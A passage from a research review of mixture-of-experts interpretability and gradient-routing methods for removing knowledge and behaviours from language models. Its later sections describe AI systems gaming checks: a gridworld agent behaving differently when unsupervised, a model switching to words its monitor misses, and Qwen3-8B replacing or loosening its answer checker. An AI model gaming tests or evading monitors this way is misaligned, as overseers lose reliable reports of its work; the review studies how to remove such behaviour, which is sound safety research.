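*RouterInterp* tests labels of this kind under harder conditions. The passages include weaker responses, and only 15% contain a token that the router sent to the expert, which is close to the real frequency. The labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, only modestly better than the 0.26 that always answering "yes" would score. The drop from above 0.8 isn't all due to the labels, because always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on the balanced test that Herbst and colleagues used, and the scoring rules in *RouterInterp* were stricter.

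*RouterInterp*'s explanation is that each expert has many unrelated jobs. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders, as Deng and colleagues did, and for each expert took the 20 that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted the descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. On average, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups, compared with one for an expert in a single subject and about 17 for a random assignment. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

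Such mixtures may be useful to the network. C code and recipes rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference, just as two features that rarely occur together can share a neuron. Load balancing over small batches adds to the mixing because it spreads each subject over many experts. Descriptions that listed an expert's various features scored higher, at 0.49 and 0.60, but were also longer.

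Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found more coherent experts by looking at what experts produce instead of when the router chooses them. A layer's output is the weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the activation of each feature in that output also splits exactly into contributions from the experts:

activation = Σⱼ gⱼ (v · uⱼ) + b

Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ is its router weight, v is a list of numbers that detects the feature, and b is a constant. In three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each with about a million features, more than half of the features had exactly one expert that contributed at least 20% of their activation on average.

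Some of these experts had a clear theme. In one, 87% of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 2% of those sampled from the other experts. Another specialised in web pages and a third in geometry. But one expert combined algorithms with exercise and health, the kind of mixture that *RouterInterp* describes. The two studies used different models and measurements, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has more experts per layer, which may allow narrower roles. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates, but they did not test this.

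### Routing by geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's formula. The score for expert i is rᵢ · x, where x, the token's list of numbers, is its hidden state. For two tokens with hidden states x and x′, the scores differ by

rᵢ · x − rᵢ · x′ = rᵢ · (x − x′)

If the hidden states are nearly the same, this difference is small for every expert, so the tokens will usually go to the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a sharper version that counts only the directions in which hidden states vary most. They conclude that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states and the router only reflects this arrangement.

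Similar scores don't imply similar hidden states. With r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1, 0), the hidden states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 9) get identical scores, because neither expert's list uses the third number. In tests on five models, similar hidden states led to similar scores, but different hidden states could lead to either similar or different ones. In their summary, Wang and colleagues call similar hidden states "necessary" for similar expert use, which goes further than these results support.

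They also explain how load balancing can stop a router from choosing experts by subject. Suppose every hidden state in a batch is the sum of a shared part m and a part of its own. The shared part pushes all the tokens towards the same experts, which raises the penalty. Under simplifying assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that the penalty is lowest when rᵢ · m is about the same for every expert, so that m no longer affects the choice. If the batch contains only code, m includes the features that distinguish code from other text, and the router learns to ignore those features. This may explain why Qiu and colleagues found so little specialisation when they balanced the load over a few texts at a time.

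Three experiments showed how hard it is to connect routing with meaning. In one, Wang and colleagues took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used when reading them. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, and so did solutions to two different problems by the same model. The solver's way of writing therefore mattered about as much as the problem. The problem may still have affected routing, since the comparison left out pairs that differed in both solver and problem. Every text was competition mathematics, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether routing separates mathematics from, say, medicine.

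In another experiment, the researchers gave a model pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain the same idea in plain or in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in a pair. Once it began to answer, the experts sometimes stayed similar and sometimes diverged, and nothing in the prompt phase predicted which would happen. Studying only how a model reads text may therefore give a wrong idea of what its experts do when it writes.

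The last layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single handwritten paragraph, raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but the error rose substantially when the text included the model's answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the last layers were already preparing the opening of the model's reply, which is the same for every prompt. Consistent with this, the effect shrank when they removed the chat formatting, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning showed no comparable effect.

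The geometric argument is correct, but it doesn't conflict with specialisation as much as the title suggests. Hidden states carry information about a text's subject, and Wang and colleagues themselves found that general web texts and mathematics texts tended to use different experts. The argument does show that the router's choices are no easier to interpret than the hidden states behind them, which researchers don't fully understand in dense models either. It also covers only which tokens an expert receives, not whether we can describe what the expert does with them.

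### Subject neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, propose a way to reconcile the two sides. They argue that specialisation by subject exists, but in sets of neurons that cut across experts. To find these sets, they gave each neuron an importance score for each kind of text:

importance = √(Σ (p a)²) × ‖w‖

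The sum is over tokens. For each token, a is the neuron's activity and p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert. ‖w‖ is the overall size of the neuron's outgoing connections. A very active neuron can still score low if its outgoing connections are weak or the router rarely uses its expert.

Zhou and colleagues studied six models with nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. In each layer they kept the top 6.25% of neurons, which is 6,144 of the 98,304 in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. These sets overlapped by 58–74% for two samples of the same kind of text and by 15–24% for samples of different kinds. Random sets would overlap by about 6%.

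They then looked at each subject's exclusive neurons, which were important only for text on that subject. They called an expert enriched for a subject if it held significantly more of that subject's exclusive neurons than its size would suggest. For example, if medicine accounts for 20% of all the exclusive neurons in a layer but 40% of those in one expert, the expert is enriched for medicine. The last column of the table shows how much larger a share of tokens these experts received from their own subject than from the others, measured on separate texts.

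| Model | Experts enriched for a given subject | Share of its exclusive neurons they hold | Extra share of its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 26 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 21 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 20 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 23% | 66% | 4 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17% | 72% | 14 points |

The experts still handle several subjects. Only 28–40% of the neurons in a subject's set were exclusive to it, and experts enriched for one subject also held neurons for others. This would explain why some researchers find that experts are associated with certain subjects while others find no clear boundaries between them.

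Some of these numbers partly follow from the method. Experts selected for holding many of a subject's neurons will hold a large share of them, so the tokens in the last column are the better evidence. The importance score also includes the router's weight, so which neurons count as important depends partly on which experts the router selects most often. Zhou and colleagues checked this by dividing each neuron's score by how often the router used its expert. Enrichment still correlated with routing in every model, but less strongly, with typical correlations of 0.16–0.38 instead of 0.37–0.67.

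The sets also depend on more than subject. The 58–74% overlap comes from texts that shared a format and a mix of sources as well as a subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free text on the same subject, the overlap averaged only 35%, closer to the figure for different subjects. "Medicine neurons" may therefore be partly neurons for medical exam questions. The reconciliation is plausible, but a set of several thousand neurons is harder to describe than an expert, so locating a subject more accurately doesn't necessarily make the model easier to understand.

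### Experts designed to be readable

Ordinary training would produce experts that are easy to understand only by chance, so some designers have tried to produce them deliberately. Monet, a 2025 design, greatly increases the number of experts so that each can have a narrower role, and lets people edit what the model can do by switching experts on or off. According to *RouterInterp*, routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows.

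*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, which makes the experts wide and keeps most of their neurons inactive for any one token. Having more neurons available and fewer in use reduces the need for features to share neurons. According to *RouterInterp*, the design needs more experts than is compute-efficient, and more than the best open models typically have.

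The experts in an ordinary layer all add their outputs to the same list of numbers, so a single entry can mix contributions from several of them. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) gives each expert its own fixed entries and lets it write only to those. A sparse autoencoder found features in this model and in a dense one, and a language model judged whether each feature's description fitted its examples better than a borrowed description did. The new design scored 0.556 and the dense model 0.489.

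The new, readable design kept only about 15% of the improvement that experts normally bring. Its average prediction error was 2.417, compared with 2.452 for dense models and 2.22 for a standard mixture of experts with slightly more computation. EMO, whose document pools produce groups of experts recognisable by subject, loses much less accuracy, but its readable unit is a group of experts, not a single expert.

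### What would settle the dispute

The evidence supports the claim that people can label many experts, if a label only has to describe what an expert does most strongly, not everything it does. The evidence that these labels predict an expert's behaviour is weaker. They predicted a good deal on carefully chosen passages, but much less on ordinary text.

Switching experts off is a more direct test. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same factual questions in many languages and looked for experts that the models used more in languages where they answered correctly. When they switched off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts for each question, the model no longer answered correctly in over 40% of cases. So a few experts can be important for recalling a particular fact. However, the method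 works only for facts that a model recalls in some languages and not in others, and these may be less securely stored than most. It also finds the experts by their routing, so it doesn't test whether people could identify them from their labels.

To test that, researchers could label every expert in a layer and use the labels to predict which tokens each expert will receive in ordinary text and which of the model's predictions will get worse when that expert is removed. They should fix their predictions before running the model and compare them with predictions from labels shuffled among the experts. If one-sentence labels predicted accurately, Herbst and colleagues would be right about narrow specialists, but if only long lists of unrelated features did, the account in *RouterInterp* would be closer to the truth.

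To show that modular networks are easier to understand than monolithic ones, researchers would also need to compare how well the same procedure works on a dense model. They could label and test blocks of neurons within its layers, or groups of features like those that Deng and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. None of the studies of whole experts makes this comparison, so even good labels for experts wouldn't yet show an advantage over a dense model.

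No study comes close to explaining a whole model through its experts. A layer that runs 8 of its 128 experts at a time can combine them in about 1.4 trillion ways, and the experts in later layers work on the output of earlier ones. The attention components are also separate from the experts. A convincing test would replace the experts in several layers with simple programs written from their labels and measure how much of the model's ability remained.

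## Can a module be removed or added without disturbing the rest?

People can use a module without understanding it, provided they know what happens when they switch it off. A developer could then give virologists a model that knows virology and give everyone else the same model with that module off. Researchers can test this kind of control by checking whether switching off the module removes the intended ability, leaves the others intact and makes the lost ability hard to restore. The natural baseline is a model that never saw the relevant data. Developers can get one by deleting that data before training, which is called filtering, but they need a separate training run for every combination of abilities they want to offer.

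Ordinary training gives no such control, because every example can change every parameter. In FlexOlmo, data owners can withdraw their expert cleanly, but only because each expert is trained separately from the other experts. Gradient routing instead trains on all the data in one run and controls which parameters each example can change.

### What each example may change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The network runs as usual, with all its parts active. Before gradient descent updates the parameters, a mask that depends on the example's label multiplies the gradients, usually by 1 to allow a change or by 0 to block it.

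Consider a network with only two parameters,

y = ax + bx

where b is the removable part. For a question about virology, x is 1 and the right answer is also 1. Both parameters start at 0. Virology examples with a label may change only b, while those without a label may change both.

If every virology example is labeled, b rises to 1 and a stays at 0. Setting b to 0 after training changes the answer from 1 to 0, so no virology knowledge remains in the network.

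If an unlabelled virology example turns up late in training, it is allowed to change a, but b already gives the right answer, so there is no error to correct and a stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It is only partial if labelled and unlabelled examples are mixed from the start. If half have labels, b learns from all of them and a from half, so b ends up at 2/3 and a at 1/3. Removing b still removes most of the answer. Filtering out the labelled examples would do worse, because the unlabelled half is enough to teach the network the whole answer.

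Absorption works only if the removable part is on when the network trains on unlabelled examples. If part b were off, the network would answer 0, and part a would have to learn virology to correct the error. This explains a result with DEMix, an older design that runs only the expert assigned to each type of data. Cloud and colleagues found that removing the expert for restricted data was useless unless every restricted example had a label.

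They also found signs of absorption in language models. In a 303-million-parameter model, they let the word "California" change only the parameters that write to one entry in the list of numbers passed between layers. After training, that entry was also closely linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those words.

In a test with children's stories, the restricted stories were those that mentioned trees or forests. When some of these had no label, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on them than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. In a virology test with a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a small group of neurons. Switching these neurons off raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short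 repair on web text and a brief attempt to restore the virology, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Some of the virology ability was in the chosen neurons, but the researchers could not switch them off and use the rest of the model without repairing it.

In *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda, two members of the team make a wider case for supervising a network's internal structure. Developers normally judge only a model's outputs. If they penalise the bad behaviour they detect, training favours any bad behaviour they miss. The agenda compares developers to a teacher who catches students cheating in a midterm. The teacher can punish them, which may teach the class to cheat more carefully, or save the information and use it to protect the final exam. Gradient routing uses labels to decide where a model learns something,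 without changing what training rewards, so it adds no incentive to hide bad behaviour. Developers can also test whether an ability has been removed by trying to restore it before release. The agenda acknowledges that useful structure may reduce performance too much, or that the structure training can produce may not make AI systems safer.

### Removing Spanish and biology

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a less disruptive version called Selective Gradient Masking. The earlier version blocked gradients partway through the network, which also disturbed learning in the layers before that point. The new one lets the gradients through and then discards the unwanted changes. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads in each layer for the restricted subject and follows the two rules in the first two rows of the table.

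| Text | While the network runs | What the text may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | Everything is on | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as safe | The removable part is off | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | Everything is on | Everything |

The first rule puts restricted knowledge in the removable part. The second trains the rest of the network to work without that part, so removing it later does less damage.

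Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and then removed the Spanish. To imitate labelling errors, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering became much less effective once a small share of the Spanish got past the filter, while masking's effectiveness declined slowly. With 1% unlabelled, masking removed nearly as much Spanish as a perfect filter would have. The masked model's English was slightly worse, about as good as a filtered model's after 80% of its training.

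They measured how much still got through as leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish error / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the removal, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, and in the largest model it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. These results are encouraging, but all the models are tiny, and two languages with mostly different words are unusually easy to separate.

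Absorption is a plausible explanation for the low leakage. When Shilov and colleagues turned off all the masks, Spanish text changed the removable part much more than English did, but it changed the other parameters almost as much as English did. The size of the changes therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish remained, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters too.

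Biology is harder to separate, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain a lot of it. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter deleted articles classified as biology, and the strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match each result. A higher number means worse performance on that subject, which is the goal only for biology.

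| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | about 6% |

The models trained on filtered data gained general knowledge because more text on other topics replaced the deleted articles. Masking removed the most biology but reduced general knowledge by about 6%. It preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but far less than the weak one. Whether masking is the better choice depends on how dangerous the remaining biology is. The removal was fairly durable, since restoring the biology took about seven times as much training data as after a standard unlearning method, which alters a finished model to suppress what it knows.

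This version doesn't yet give developers two good models from one training run. The model learned biology so inefficiently that its penalty on the subject was 85% even before the removal. With looser masks, the penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after, which is closer to what a developer would need to serve both biologists and the public.

### A core and several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), designed to serve several kinds of user from one model. Each layer has a large core module that is always on and a small module for each restricted subject. Labels determine which module runs in training, and whoever operates the finished model decides which modules to switch on, with no learned router in either case.

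Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module but trains the core only some of the time (30% in the stories test and 50% in a larger one). Training the core more often makes the complete model better at the subject, but the model also keeps more of that knowledge when the module is off. General text always trains the core, sometimes with a randomly chosen module on, so the core learns to work with or without it.

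Prediction errors are hard to compare between subjects, so the researchers convert them into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to reach this model's error / training steps in the ordinary model's full run

Suppose an ordinary model's error on virology is 2.4 after 3,000 training steps and 2.0 when training ends at step 10,000. If GRAM has an error of 2.4 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 3,000 / 10,000 = 0.3. If switching the module on lowers the error to 2.0, the ratio is 1. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for abilities the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose. In practice a model can't reach 0, because knowing English is enough to predict many of the words in a virology paper.

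The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. The table compares GRAM with three alternatives. For the third row, the researchers trained a core model and then a separate adapter for each topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after attempts to restore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
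| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Core model with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary model with later unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched the filtered models with one training run instead of five. Its ratio was 0.77 on topics it should have lost, and the filtered models did no better, because a model can learn much of what it needs for a story about aliens from other children's stories. DEMix, which has no shared core, scored only 0.25 on general stories because each expert had to learn basic language separately.

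Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each made up 0.25% of the training text. GRAM again roughly matched separate filtered models in the abilities it kept and those it lost, and the lost abilities were about as hard to restore.

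The core model with adapters did about as well in this test, which weakens the case for GRAM because training adapters on a finished core is simpler. GRAM did better when only half the training text had labels. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85, as expected from absorption.

GRAM's modules also combined better than the adapters, which interfered with each other. GRAM's virology score stayed the same when all four modules were on, even though they had never been on together in training. The four modules allow 16 combinations, so one training run could replace 16 runs on filtered data. Unlike EMO's users, GRAM's developers have to choose the subjects before training.

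Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the subjects they had not seen, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, and only larger ones learn much that is specific to virology. The trend is encouraging for both methods, but there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's score for retained virology at 5 billion parameters was also unexpectedly high, which the researchers attribute to their training settings.

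### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of training, but most developers already have models they would like to control. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts in three mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. In each layer, its method, REX, finds the eight experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text, copies them and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, while general text runs without the copies and changes only the original experts. Extra penalties push the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.

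Removing the copies took away only part of the knowledge, because some remained in the original experts and in parts of the model that this training didn't change. Jin and colleagues therefore added a conventional unlearning step to target what was left. The table shows how one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25. The last column gives the score after further training on ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material.

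| Version | Score | Score after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | Not tested |
| Cleanup only | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| The same, with the new experts attached during further training | 32.4 | 42.8 |

Putting the new experts back into the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8, so these experts hold much of the knowledge. Adding them also didn't disturb the rest of the model, since the score on MMLU, the general exam, was 80.1 with them and 77.2 without. In another of the models, removing the new experts lowered the hazardous-biology score by 15 points, while removing the same number of original experts at random hardly changed it.

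Cleanup alone produced most of the effect on the first test, but that effect almost disappeared with further training. The removable experts made the result last longer, especially when they were attached during that training and could absorb new hazardous knowledge before the developer removed them. But a company that publishes the smaller model would withhold these experts, so anyone who trained the public version further would do so without them. The closest comparison is the fourth row, where the score rose to 63.0. REX therefore seems better at protecting a model during its developer's own training than after its release.

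### Knowledge that subjects share

Removing knowledge of hazardous biology with REX also lowered the models' scores on ordinary biology. Ten biology and health subjects account for 15% of the questions in MMLU, but for 57–75% of the marks the models lost. Researchers call abilities entangled when learning one involves learning much of another. No mask can completely separate two subjects that depend on the same facts. A developer can either remove those facts and weaken the permitted subject, or keep them and leave some of the restricted subject in the model.

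*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, all articles shared 500 neurons, and each article also used its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000 others. Training on an article could change the shared neurons, but training on all the other articles tended to overwrite any fact that appeared only once. The neurons selected for an article had much less interference, so they learned such facts first and left little error for the shared neurons to correct.

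Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article. The model kept facts that also appeared elsewhere or that it could infer from other articles. The same happened when Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without the article. That should satisfy an owner who only wants to withdraw data, as in FlexOlmo, but a developer trying to remove a dangerous ability may need the surviving facts removed too.

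*LoKiFormer* (2026) reports that removing one part of a model's separate knowledge memory mainly harmed a single subject. In the case of algebra, performance fell by 31.8%. Such results are useful, but algebra is an exam category, and other abilities may be harder to remove without harming the rest of the model. Planning a cyberattack, for example, draws on programming, networking and ordinary reasoning, all of which most users need.

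Removing a subject also depends on labels. Absorption helps with examples a labeller misses if they resemble the labelled ones, but it can't be expected to help with a danger nobody has thought of.

A model can also regain missing knowledge while it is working, from a document in the prompt or a web search. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. A very capable model might even work out the missing knowledge itself. *Selective modularity* argues that removal is still worthwhile because it makes the model less effective and forces it to gather or derive the information where people can monitor it. This is a reasonable argument for removal as one safeguard among several, but it weakens as models get better at research.

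### From knowledge to conduct

Removing a model's knowledge of virology limits what it can do, whatever its goals. Controlling its conduct is a different problem, because a model that cheats on a programming test uses much the same skills as one that solves it honestly. Removing those skills would make the model useless for programming, so the developer needs to remove the tendency to cheat while keeping the skills.

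The first gradient-routing experiments included a simple version of this problem. An agent on a five-by-five grid could go to a diamond or a ghost. Its supervisor could only sometimes see which it had reached, and the agent could tell when it was being supervised. With ordinary rewards and penalties, it learned to avoid ghosts when supervised and go to nearby ghosts when unsupervised. Cloud and colleagues instead used the supervised cases to train one module for diamonds and another for ghosts. When they ran only the diamond module, the agent went for diamonds even without supervision.

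*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers didn't intend. In one example, a model gets a point for naming the colour of a banana and, by mistake, a small bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". A monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". If developers subtract points whenever the monitor flags a word, the model learns to say "indeed" every time.

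The GRAFT method adds two adapters to a trained model, one of which is removable. During training, a monitor flags some answers. Flagged answers can change only the removable adapter, while all others can change both. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding it. The adapter that will be kept is sometimes trained alone, usually on tasks where cheating is impossible. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

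In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the code that would check its answer. It could cheat by replacing the check, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first. With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the check but deleted the rule about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, it cheated often during training but almost never after the removal, and the share of problems it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The routing made a difference, because when the researchers let every answer change both adapters and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

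However, the result may be little evidence of absorption, because the model could already earn full reward by replacing the check and so had little reason to discover the cheats that the monitor would miss. This isn't the whole explanation, since in some of the smaller tests the model used undetectable cheats throughout training and GRAFT still removed most of them. Even so, Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak. They also warn that GRAFT can fail if the detected cheats have too little in common with the undetected ones, or if the model cheats so consistently that it never learns to do the task.

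They got a more surprising result when they trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, whereas a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30%. This suggests that GRAFT removed a tendency to cheat as well as particular tricks. But the researchers trained only one model with each method, and without that prompt most methods had similarly low rates of cheating. A model that ignores an instruction to cheat is also disobeying its user, which its developer may not always want.

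Reward hacking is still a much narrower target than a goal. A model with the goal of gaining influence could pursue it through honest work, persuasion or theft, and deleting what it had learned about one of these would leave the goal in place. Nobody has shown that training gathers a language model's goals in one removable part, the way LeCun's design puts them in the cost module. Conduct is also harder to check than knowledge. Developers can test whether knowledge is gone by trying hard to elicit it, but a model may behave well in every test and badly in a situation the tests didn't include.

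Some researchers try to control a model by strengthening parts of it instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that were especially active when the model began to reason. Multiplying the router weights of two of these experts by 64 raised the model's score from 73.3% to 83.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 63.3% to 73.3% on the 2025 competition. Each competition has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to three problems. The researchers had also used the 2024 set to choose the number of experts and the multiplier. With a multiplier of 512, the score on that set fell to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues call the idea of a "cognitive expert" hypothetical. The experiment shows that changing two experts can affect reasoning, but not that people can adjust it reliably.

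### A test at frontier scale

The largest language model that Roland and colleagues trained with GRAM has 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 500 times as large. They measured prediction error and did not test whether their modules survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. A convincing test would put a full-size model through all its usual training and measure what people can do with it.

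The developers should choose several restricted subjects, including at least one that overlaps heavily with something useful, such as virology with medicine. They should label the data with the imperfect classifiers they would use in practice. With all the modules on, the model should do as well as an ordinary one. With a module off, it should do no better than a filtered model on realistic tasks in that subject, and about as well on neighbouring subjects. An outside team should then try to restore the ability in both models, with the same budget for each. The team should also test whether the model can make up for the missing knowledge with documents and web access, since people would use it that way.

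A filtered model of that size would be very expensive, but the developers could get some of the same information from an invented subject. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a similar approach on a smaller scale. Researchers insert personal information into chosen parameters of a language model, then check whether an unlearning method targets those parameters. For a frontier model, developers could write thousands of documents about a fictional branch of chemistry, leave a known share unlabelled and scatter them all through the training data. The model would have no other source for these facts. If it could still answer questions about them after the removal better than it could by guessing from real chemistry, some of the facts would have leaked into the rest of the network.

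For conduct, the test should use long tasks where a model has many ways to cheat, and include kinds of cheating unknown to the people who build the monitor. If removing the module also stopped those kinds, and the model still performed well without cheating, the method would have removed something more general than the behaviour it was trained on. If only the known kinds disappeared, developers would still need to anticipate each kind of misconduct.
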